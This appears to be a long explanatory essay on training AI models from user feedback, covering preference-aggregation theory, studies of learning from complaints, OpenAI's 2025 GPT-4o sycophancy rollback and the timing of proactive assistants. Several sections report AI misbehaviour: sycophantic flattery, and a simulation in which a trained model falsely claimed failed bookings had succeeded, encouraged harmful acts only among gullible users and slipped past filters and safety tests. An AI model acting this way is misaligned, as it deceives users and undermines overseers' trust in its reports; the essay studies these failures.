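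Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always tell from comparisons alone which option is better on average, however many comparisons it has. To use the numbers from their proof, suppose silence is worth 0 and an alert is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. The alert is worth 1 on average, so alerting is better. If the alert is instead equally likely to be worth 1 or −3, its average is −1 and silence is better. In both cases, each option wins half the comparisons.

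Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, are less pessimistic, because they assume that people choose inconsistently. Someone who is almost indifferent picks nearly at random, while someone with a strong preference nearly always picks the same option, so the pooled win rates partly reflect how strongly people feel. In the alert example, if the user chooses silence 57% of the time when the alert is a slight nuisance and 5% of the time when it is very useful, silence wins about 47% of all comparisons, and the pooled scores favour the alert, as the average does. If she chooses more consistently, picking silence 73% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second, silence wins 58% and the pooled scores wrongly favour silence again.

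Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the trained assistant delivers. For standard methods, distortion grows at least in proportion to β, which measures how consistently people choose. No method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below about half of β. These are worst-case results, and an ordinary product may do much better.

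Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three users rank beef lasagne first, lentil lasagne second and salad last, while two users rank lentil first, beef second and salad last. A dish gets one point from each user for every dish that user ranks below it. Beef wins with 8 points to lentil's 7. If the two lentil fans falsely rank beef last, beef drops to 6 and lentil wins.

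Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody. But with k labellers, any method that removes all incentive to misreport can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. They propose combining the labellers' estimated preferences with a median, which leaves them little to gain from lying under some extra assumptions.

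Few users who press thumbs-down are likely to plan like this. But some do think about how a platform will use their reactions, like the interviewee who avoided the "Not interested" button for other people's sake and so misstated her own interest.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, drops the assumption of a single score. The model predicts a range of values for each output, to reflect how much people's judgements vary with the hidden context. In one version it gives each output a mean, m, and a standard deviation, s, and calculates:

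P(a preferred to b) = Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that people will choose output a about 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2, the figure falls to 64%. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A second version divides each output's probability among ten fixed scores.

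The predicted spreads are used to calculate r², a measure of hidden context. It equals the variance of the outputs' means divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within outputs. When r² is 1, the outputs account for all the variation, and when it is near 0, hidden context accounts for nearly all of it.

The team tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. Half of the labels identify the more helpful and honest reply, and the other half identify the more harmless one. When the halves are combined, the annotator's instruction becomes hidden context. The team trained models based on Meta's language model Llama 2 on each half and on both together.

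| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without any label identifying it. Judging replies by the low end of their predicted range also made the models less likely to favour harmful replies, while barely affecting how well they judged helpfulness.

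r² is hard to interpret on its own, since one version gives 0.53 for the mixture and the other gives 0.53 for harmlessness alone. The researchers could see the drop because they could compare the mixture with its unmixed halves. A company with pooled complaints usually has no unmixed data for that comparison.

The method would not correct the alert's ranking either. Silence wins 80% of the comparisons, so the formula requires silence's mean to be higher than the alert's by 0.84 times the combined spread. A small gap with a small spread fits as well as a large gap with a large spread, but either way the model wrongly ranks silence higher on average. Comparisons with other outputs could help determine the spread. If it is wide, the company would know that something is missing, but not whether it is the user or the moment.

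Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that separate spreads also don't record who disagrees. Suppose one meal plan contains two beef dishes, both of which a vegetarian dislikes. Another contains one beef dish and one lentil dish, and a meat-eater dislikes the lentils as much as the vegetarian dislikes the beef. All the dishes have equally wide spreads, so the spreads don't show that the first plan disappoints the same person twice. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of complete reward functions, intended to include one that suits each group, without knowing who belongs to which group. They accept that the problem doesn't arise when a model judges one reply at a time.

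Keeping two judgements from the same person together can also help. Halpern and colleagues report that with only one comparison per person, a system can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of types. A company that separates ratings from user IDs, as Anthropic does, can't link one person's ratings across conversations.

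### Whether averaging cancels the differences

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that people's differences cancel out in a large enough dataset under certain conditions, so that pooled comparisons rank outputs by their average value. The deviations from an output's average value must be independent from one output to the next and follow the same distribution for every output, with no gap around zero. Hasty misjudgements that affect all outputs alike would meet these conditions.

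The alert doesn't qualify because its value is 2.2 below its average in 80% of moments and 8.8 above it in the other 20%, while the value of silence never changes. Collecting more comparisons would only confirm that silence wins 80% of them.

Real disagreements often depend on the output too. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged the same pairs of replies. Leaving out mild differences, they found that annotators disagreed about which reply was better for 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and identified the causes, allowing several per pair. Reply length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. Errors in the replies played a part in only 14% and 24%.

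Long replies divide people in a way that medium ones may not, so the condition of identical deviations fails. The annotators judged prepared pairs, not help that had interrupted them, so we can learn little about bad timing from the figures.

Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models predicted similar score gaps for disputed pairs and for pairs people agreed on. Taking a majority vote among annotators before training contributes to this, because it turns a three-to-one split into a unanimous verdict. For the alert, it would turn 80% into 100%, and training would keep pushing the two scores further apart. Training on every annotator's label didn't solve the problem. Models that predicted a spread of scores were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

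Even when the differences cancel, the result is only the best policy that treats all people and moments alike. In the alert example, that policy is to alert every time, which is worth 1.2 per moment, while alerting only at the right moments is worth 2.0.

### Whether a capable model can infer the context

Even when the data doesn't record context separately, the text may reveal it. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, most prompts in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, while most in the other half were ordinary requests. Models trained on the combined data could therefore infer from the prompt which instruction applied and respond accordingly. To keep the context hidden, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. The r² figures for the combined data come from this altered set, so they apply to cases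 where the text gives no clue to the context.

Models can learn to use clues that are rare in their training data. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a model trained on feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise those users from what they had written and behaved badly only with them. Inferring context therefore helps people only if their approval is a good guide to what they need.

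How much a clue helps also depends on its strength. Suppose the assistant can read the user's calendar, and one kind of entry appears in 90% of the moments when she needs the alert and 10% of those when she doesn't. When that entry is present, the alert is preferred in about 69% of comparisons. A reward model that receives the calendar will therefore favour alerting whenever the entry appears, which yields 1.72 per moment, close to the maximum of 2.0.

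Now suppose the entry appears in 60% of the moments when she needs the alert and 20% of the others. It is still informative, but the alert now wins only 43% of comparisons when the entry is present and 11% when it is absent. The reward model scores silence higher either way, so the user gains nothing from the clue. With pooled comparisons, a clue helps only if it is strong enough to change which output wins most often.

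The objection therefore holds when the request or conversation makes the relevant facts fairly clear, for example when a user has mentioned that she is vegetarian. It is weakest for unrequested help such as the alert, because the user has typed nothing that would let a model infer she is busy.

### Whether serving the majority is acceptable

Sometimes a company has to choose one output for everyone, and any choice will disappoint some people. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy makes sense when the system can't tell users apart, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Borda count has an advantage here because it counts only how many alternatives an output beats for each person, not by how much, so a small group with extreme views can't dominate the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

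Whether a majority should decide also depends on why the company is asking for feedback. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes judgements that extend the designers' own views, judgements that serve as evidence, and judgements that carry authority because the annotators represent the public. A majority can be good evidence on a factual question if most of the judges are competent, but most home cooks would miss a dangerous processing time for canned beans. Majority rule is a common way to settle disputes among people with authority, especially if those who lose one vote can win another. But Coyne argues that annotators have such authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and customers who happen to press a feedback button are not such a sample.

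The college assistant's customers, for example, are mostly well off, so their votes are little evidence of whether poorer students need to hear about the Pell Grant. A group's influence on the scores depends on its share of the comparisons, so a group that rates often can have far more influence than its size justifies. Lin and Brown prove that a group with a large enough share determines the entire ranking. With ten outputs, a share above 90% is always enough, and a smaller share is enough if the disagreements are only about outputs that the group ranks far apart.

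Pooling may not even follow the majority, since output B came first in the earlier table although most people preferred A. *Differential Voting* (2026) offers training procedures that imitate other voting rules, which would let a company choose its rule openly. Another rule might put A first, but it would not help with the alert, because when there are only two options, any rule that follows the majority picks the one that wins 80% of the comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that dividing voters into groups doesn't by itself remove the problems of combining their votes.

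The case for majority rule is weaker still when the system could give different people different outputs. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) compares making one choice for everyone with choosing separately for each user, when there are two options. If z is the probability that a given user prefers the first option, the best single choice satisfies a share of users equal to the larger of average(z) and 1 − average(z). Choosing separately satisfies a share equal to the larger of z and 1 − z, averaged across users, which is never less. If each user always prefers the same option, choosing separately raises the share from 80% to 100% when users split 80/20, and from 50% to 100% when they split evenly. The formula weights every preference equally, so it understates the gain when the minority has more at stake, as the students who need the grant do.

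In the original alert example, both preferences belong to the same user. She wants silence while she is putting on her coat and an alert when she has lost track of time, and these wishes don't conflict. Majority rule settles conflicts between people, so it gives no reason to suppress alerts in the 20% of cases where she is about to miss an appointment just because she wants silence in the other 80%.

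## Wrong outputs, and correct ones that users dislike

Pooling complaints across users does the least harm when the outputs were wrong, but people also complain about correct answers. Before a company changes anything for everyone, it needs to know how strongly a complaint indicates an error.

How strongly a complaint suggests an error depends on how much more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers contain an error, and users object to 40% of those and to 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they object to 20 wrong ones and 95 right ones, so 17% of the answers they object to (20 in 115) are wrong, more than three times the overall rate of 5%. A complaint is therefore a reason to check the answer, but not to change it for everybody.

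The chance that a complaint points to an error can depend heavily on what the user writes. Few people who receive the right oven temperature will reply with a different one. If 5% of answers are wrong, and users send a specific correction for 30% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, a correction has a 61% chance of pointing to an error. When the correct answer is bad news, a complaint may be no evidence of an error. People who hope to eat a lasagne left on the counter overnight may object to the correct answer, that it is unsafe, as often as to a wrong one, and then the chance of an error stays at 5%.

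These rates are invented. Two research teams have tested how useful real complaints are for improving answers, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Learning from every complaint

Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M users were mostly trying out and comparing models, whereas WildChat users had everyday tasks. Feedback became more common as conversations went on, and from the fifth user message onwards, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback.

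People can recognise such feedback fairly reliably. Two of the researchers separately labelled about half the conversations. When sorting messages into praise, complaint or neither, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The language model they used for larger samples, GPT-4o-mini, did much worse. On complete conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. It was 42% accurate at telling feedback from other messages. Labelling every message as feedback would have scored higher, since about two-thirds of the messages in this test contained feedback. Some of the disappointing results that follow may therefore reflect the model's failure to detect complaints rather than any flaw in the complaints themselves.

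Praise was an unreliable sign of quality. The team measured toxicity in samples of 1,000 user messages and found that, in both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising models for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. A system that reinforces every praised answer would learn from these users too.

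Complaints, by contrast, rarely seemed to be about refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers in every sample, and they were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among others. Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints and asked whether they could use the content to produce better answers.

They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, write two new answers to each request that had led to a complaint. It wrote the fresh answer from the user's request alone, and the rewritten answer from the request, the original answer and the complaint. A reward model then scored the answers twice, once with the complaint included in the request and once without it. The table shows how often one answer beat another for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

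| Comparison | Scorer saw the complaint | Scorer did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer beats the original | 81% | 86% |
| Rewritten answer beats the original | 89% | 61% |
| Rewritten answer beats the fresh one | 48% | 19% |

The last row matters most because the same model wrote both answers but used the complaint for only one. On WildChat, the equivalent figures were even lower, at 44% and 9%.

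The 19% is less damning than it looks, because personal complaints and easily fixed errors would both produce a low figure. Suppose a vegetarian gets a recipe for beef lasagne and asks for one without meat. The fresh answer is probably a good beef lasagne, and the rewritten answer is a lentil one. A scorer that sees only "a lasagne recipe" has no reason to prefer lentils, and it would be right for most people who type those words. If the complaint is instead about an oven set to 80 °C, the stronger model will probably get the temperature right without help, so the rewritten answer has no advantage.

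The 48% is harder to explain away, because the scorer knew what the user had objected to and the answer that took the objection into account still won only about half the time. The complaint did influence the rewritten answers, since they beat the originals far more often when the scorer could see it. But the rewritten answers may have kept weaknesses from the originals, which the model writing the fresh answers never saw. The scorer may also have been poor at working out what the user wanted from the request and complaint together.

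Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answers to the original requests. They tested the trained models on MTBench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat data.

| Training answers | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
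|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of complaints gave the best scores on MTBench but the worst WildBench scores of the three trained versions. With LMSYS data, it improved Vicuna's MTBench score but not Mistral's, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores.

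One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests spell out what the user wants. Training on rewritten answers teaches a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed, which may help with a short, vague question but gets in the way when the instructions are already clear. This is what one would expect if many of the complaints were personal. For example, a model might learn from one user's request for more detail to give everyone more detail. Liu and colleagues did not separate personal complaints from the others, though they acknowledge that people differ in how much explanation they like, among other things.

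### Learning from complaints that apply to everyone

Don-Yehiya and colleagues added that separation in their 2026 study by using the language-model classifier described earlier as a filter. The filter keeps complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing crucial information, which made up 47.9% of the real complaints, and discards those that reflect taste or personal circumstances.

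The filter comes close to a test for wrong outputs, but it classifies the user's complaint without establishing that the user is right. Someone who wrongly insists that lasagne bakes at 80 °C is also alleging a factual error, and that complaint could pass if the filter's model doesn't detect the mistake.

To study cases with a known answer, the team first created their own errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions and had another model insert one of four kinds of error into each, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. That model also wrote three versions of a user's complaint. One explained how to fix the error, one only described the problem, and one only said that the answer was wrong.

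Two models then tried to repair the answers. The larger one, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86% of the errors without any complaint and 96% with the full explanation. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the explanation raised the share from 49% to 81%. Telling the models only that the answer was wrong, and a thumbs-down conveys no more than that, added about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. When the answer had reversed cause and effect, this bare complaint reduced the large model's success rate by about 5 points.

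They repeated the experiment with 1,000 real complaints that had passed the filter. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revised answer had resolved the complaint. In a separate test, it was given the answers written with and without the complaint, but not the complaint itself, and chose the better one.

| Real complaints | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved without using the complaint | 70% | 26% |
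| Resolved using the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the answer that used the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred it when only that answer had resolved the complaint | 34.0% | 54.0% |

The last row covers cases where one answer had dealt with the user's objection and the other hadn't. There were 215 of these for the large model and 274 for the small one, but for the large model the judge chose the answer that hadn't dealt with the objection 63% of the time.

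The judge could generally detect errors. It preferred an original answer at least 96% of the time over a deliberately damaged copy that differed in little but the inserted error. But two full revisions differ in many ways. Models that revised without seeing the complaint made more changes to style, while those that saw it made more changes to facts, completeness and logic. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favoured polish over the correction.

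They also found that models are worse at judging repairs they couldn't make themselves. On the artificial errors, they had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of the small model's answers, only one of which fixed the error. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72% when it had needed the complaint to do so. Users' complaints are most useful when they contain information the model lacks, which is also when an AI judge is least likely to detect the improvement.

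The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for artificial ones. When annotators checked the judge's verdicts on whether an answer had resolved the complaint, kappa was 0.81 for the artificial errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints, based on 63 answers. Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most answers. If the judge and the annotator each answered "resolved" 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of answers by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would correspond to agreement on about 76%. That is still only a little better than chance, and the whole result depends on these verdicts.

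"Resolved" also means only that the new answer did what the user asked for in the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that, with real complaints, this doesn't guarantee a better answer. If a user writes only "that's wrong", nobody can tell from the complaint whether the revision is right. An answer that adopts a user's correction counts as resolved even if the user is mistaken.

### What the two studies disagree about

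Both teams accept that users often complain for good reason and that a stronger model can fix many problems without reading the complaint. They disagree about what it means when a general-purpose scorer rates an answer written without using the complaint higher than one that used it. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the complaint was a noisy guide to a better answer, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the scorer is often mistaken in such cases.

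Sorting the complaints removes part of the conflict. About 48 of every 100 real complaints pass the filter. For the large model, using the complaint raises the share resolved by 19 percentage points, or about nine of the original 100 complaints. For the small model, the gain is about 13 of the original 100. A study that uses all 100 could easily find little average benefit, because the useful corrections are a small minority and the personal complaints may make answers worse for other people. This calculation is rough because it relies on uncertain judgements of what counts as resolved.

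The criticism of the scorer leaves other questions open. The judge that preferred the unfixed answers hadn't seen the complaint, so its verdicts are most comparable to Liu and colleagues' 19%. When Liu and colleagues showed the scorer the complaint, the rewritten answers still won only 48% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on their filtered complaints. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but the two studies' only direct evidence on that point is the fall in WildBench scores. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, so a general bias towards polish wouldn't easily explain why one score rose and the other fell.

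The missing experiment is to train one model on the complaints that passed the filter and another on those that didn't, then check both models' answers against known facts. If the disagreement is mainly about scope, the first model should improve on both kinds of question, and most of the loss in accuracy should appear in the second.

### How an assistant learns to avoid unwelcome answers

An assistant that accepted every correction would resolve every complaint, including those from users who were wrong. Training on approval can push an assistant toward doing this, and it probably contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

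The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI later said that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, published on 2 May, was more cautious. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model more sycophantic. In particular, they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI believed the new signal from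 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

Weakening one signal can reverse an assistant's behaviour. Suppose training scores each answer about the overnight lasagne from 0 to 1 on correctness and on approval. Telling the user to throw it away scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for approval. Telling the user that it is fine scores 0 for correctness and 0.9 for approval.

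| Weight on correctness | Weight on approval | "Throw it away" | "It's fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

A modest change in the weights gives the dangerous answer the higher reward, although neither the facts nor the users have changed. Several adjustments that each shift the weights slightly could together have the same effect, even if none would alone.

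OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training signal. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but users' approval can't show whether a model has learned to please them at the expense of the truth. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage and released the model because of the users' reactions. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

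OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed, so the episode doesn't prove that thumbs-down ratings alone cause flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly notes that most earlier research found more flattery after training on preferences but didn't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training method. The episode is stronger evidence that approval can't be the only safeguard, since users' approval of the new model persuaded OpenAI to release it.

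OpenAI first proposed giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help when a bad answer has consequences the user notices. Someone who eats the lasagne and gets sick may think less of the assistant. But many people who eat doubtful food don't get sick, and they would stay satisfied with a wrong answer.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company later added a more direct remedy by scoring answers in realistic conversations for flattery and using the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are large improvements, but this training can't be expected to remove forms of flattery that the score misses.

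After OpenAI launched GPT-5, which flattered users less, many users asked for the old model back. A commenter in *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the company could conclude either that flattery is dangerous or that a model's popularity depends on it. The commenter added that the launch had also lowered usage limits and, in effect, given users less capable models. The complaints therefore can't show how many people missed the flattery, and a company that counted them all as evidence of error might have restored the flattery.

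Flattery is also more common on some subjects than others. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, used an automatic classifier to look for flattery in conversations where people sought advice. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and held its position when challenged. It found flattery in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Facts can rarely settle a disagreement on either subject, so a model may have little basis for disputing the user's view.

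Replacing users with AI graders doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports an experiment on the written criteria that such graders apply. When the criteria treated supportiveness or courtesy as validating the user and avoiding disagreement, training amplified this into more agreeable behaviour. The paper's claim covers only criteria of that kind. A grader can reward kindness without rewarding agreement if its criteria distinguish the two.

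### When only some users reward bad answers

An assistant that can tell users apart may learn to mislead only those who reward it for doing so, rather than users in general. This happened in the simulation mentioned earlier from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers repeatedly collected simulated user ratings of a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained it to produce more of what the users liked and less of what they disliked.

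Their booking task is a clear case of a correct but unwelcome output. A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the trip or kept asking for details as if the booking had not failed.

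The model that learned to single out 2% of users was trained on another task, in which users discussed personal problems such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers made the susceptible users gullible or overdependent on the assistant. These users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded sensible advice.

This happens when a system wrongly treats approval as a personal preference. In the earlier formula, encouragement to take drugs has a high a(u, y) for a susceptible user, so a system that maximises satisfaction will offer it to them. Narrowing the scope of the complaint keeps the system from applying the wrong lesson to other people, but the person who complained still gets a worse answer.

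The harm was also difficult to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change after training, and they showed no difference from the original model when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples didn't help much in the drug conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the model's test scores, which could give a company false confidence.

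The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful answers before training. This often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified harmful replies as for the user's own good.

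The researchers simulated all the users and their ratings, and chose situations in which they expected trouble. They describe part of the set-up as unrealistic. The results show what training can do when some users reward harmful answers, but not how often this happens in real products. Larger models showed the same pattern, including a 27-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 2 family, about three times the size of the Llama model.

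Evidence from real people has since made parts of the mechanism more plausible. In Liu and colleagues' logs, some users praised models for complying with inappropriate requests, and GPT-4o became more agreeable after an update in which its developer added users' ratings to training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and others, from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. None of these cases shows that a commercial assistant has learned to single out susceptible users.

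### When correctness should outweigh approval

If someone can check an answer without relying on the user's approval, that check should determine whether the answer is acceptable. Booking records show whether a ticket exists, food safety advice helps establish whether a lasagne is safe to eat, and running a program shows whether it works. Approval can then help choose between answers that pass. A user may prefer a brief, sympathetic warning about the lasagne to a lecture on bacteria, and the assistant can learn this preference without learning to call the food safe.

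Training can enforce this order of priority by rejecting answers that fail the check before comparing the rest on approval. A false answer that fails this pass-or-fail check can't make up for it by being popular, as it could with the weights in the lasagne example. The disadvantage is that the checker's mistakes become decisive.

Those mistakes can be common. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a language model with web access to find factual errors in answers. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did, though neither could be assumed to be right.

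A complaint should therefore still count as evidence of an error after a check has cleared the answer. In the opening example, a specific correction had a 61% chance of pointing to an error. Suppose a checker clears 95% of correct answers but misses 30% of errors. If it clears this one, the chance of an error falls to 33%, still high enough to justify human review. If the checker shares the assistant's gaps in knowledge and misses 90% of such errors, the chance falls only to 60%, so the company learns almost nothing from the check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that AI judges may often be in this position when a user knows something the model doesn't.

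The most useful checks draw on information that neither the assistant nor the user's mood has influenced, such as a current timetable or an expert's assessment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in its work on users in distress, the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reduced by 65–80% the answers that fell short of its standards. The experts' standards defined a good answer, rather than users' ratings, because someone in distress may give a high rating to a reply that an expert would consider harmful.

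Complaints can also help find answers to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both include a test of how models perform in cases flagged by users. The first places this test under hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. When complaints are used this way, one food scientist's objection to a canning recipe can lead to a correction for everybody if the facts support it, but the content of the lasagne warning should stay the same even after a thousand thumbs-downs.

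The number of complaints matters more when they can't be checked against facts. If most users find a correct recipe tedious to read, their reaction is the best evidence of how well it reads. Relationship advice usually involves both facts and preferences. An assistant shouldn't change its answer about whether a partner's messages contain a threat because the user dislikes it, since that is partly a question of fact. But it should let her decide whether to talk through her feelings before hearing any advice.

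## Ill-timed outputs

An output can be correct and still ill-timed, such as a recipe that arrives while the user is in a meeting. Bad timing is mainly a problem for proactive assistants, which offer help or act without being asked. They have to decide when the user would want the recipe, which a user who asks for one has already decided.

### When an interruption is worthwhile

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out principles for software that shares the initiative with its user, using a Microsoft system called LookOut that helped people schedule meetings. The system can't be sure whether the user wants help, so it weighs the possible outcomes by their probability. Lecture slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, give the calculation. If p is the probability that the user wants help:

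value of acting = p × (value of acting when help is wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when it isn't)

The value of staying silent has the same form, and the system chooses whichever is higher.

The rule becomes simpler if silence is worth 0, wanted help is worth B, and every interruption subtracts C. Interrupting is then worth p × B − C, so the system should interrupt only if p is greater than C / B.

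Suppose a dinner suggestion has a benefit of 8 and a 0.5 probability of being wanted.

| Moment | Cost of interrupting | Lowest worthwhile p | Value of interrupting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 1 | 0.125 | 3 | Interrupt |
| During a meeting | 6 | 0.75 | −2 | Stay silent |

The suggestion and the chance that the user wants it are the same in both rows, and only the disruption (C) differs. If the assistant interrupts the meeting anyway and the user dismisses the suggestion, the assistant can't tell from the dismissal which number was wrong. She may not have wanted dinner ideas at all (low p), the recipe may have been poor (low B), or the moment may have been bad (high C).

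The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose a suggestion has a benefit of 4, and the disruption from interrupting is 3 now but will be 1 in half an hour. Interrupting now has a net benefit of 1, so the rule allows it, but interrupting later has a net benefit of 3 if the suggestion is just as useful then. Waiting is better as long as the suggestion's benefit stays above 2. The assistant should therefore interrupt now only if that is better than both staying silent and interrupting at the best later opportunity.

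Waiting can also help when interrupting later would be just as disruptive, because the assistant may learn more about what the user wants. Suppose that interrupting always subtracts 1 from the value of an output, and that doing it now is worth 3. In ten minutes, the user will open either a shopping list, which shows that she wants dinner ideas, or a takeaway app, which shows that she doesn't. If the assistant waits, it gets 7 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 3.5. If there is a 20% chance that she will settle on dinner before then, the average falls to 2.8 and interrupting now is better.

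### Choosing a moment in a live chat

In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can choose a good moment to speak. Their benchmark, PITCH, fixes the message and varies only its place in a group chat. Groups of two to four people chatted by text for 15 to 25 minutes, either planning a trip or event or discussing a research topic. They then wrote factual messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed, such as details of a train service. For each message, group members marked the best point in the chat and the range of acceptable points, or said that it should not appear. The 89 participants produced 384 messages and 1,091 judgements across 35 conversations.

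Only 44 of the judgements were that a message should not appear at all, which is unsurprising because the participants wrote the messages themselves. A badly placed message in PITCH is therefore nearly always a good message at the wrong time. The researchers also removed phrases such as "as you mentioned earlier", which would have revealed the right place.

They then had 15 models, in 28 configurations, place the messages. In the live version, a model saw the chat one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to send the message. The table shows the average results.

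| Who chose the point | What they could see | At someone's best point | Within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models | The chat so far and the next five turns | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models | The chat so far | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| People from outside the group | The chat so far | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | Nothing | 3.7% | 25.5% |

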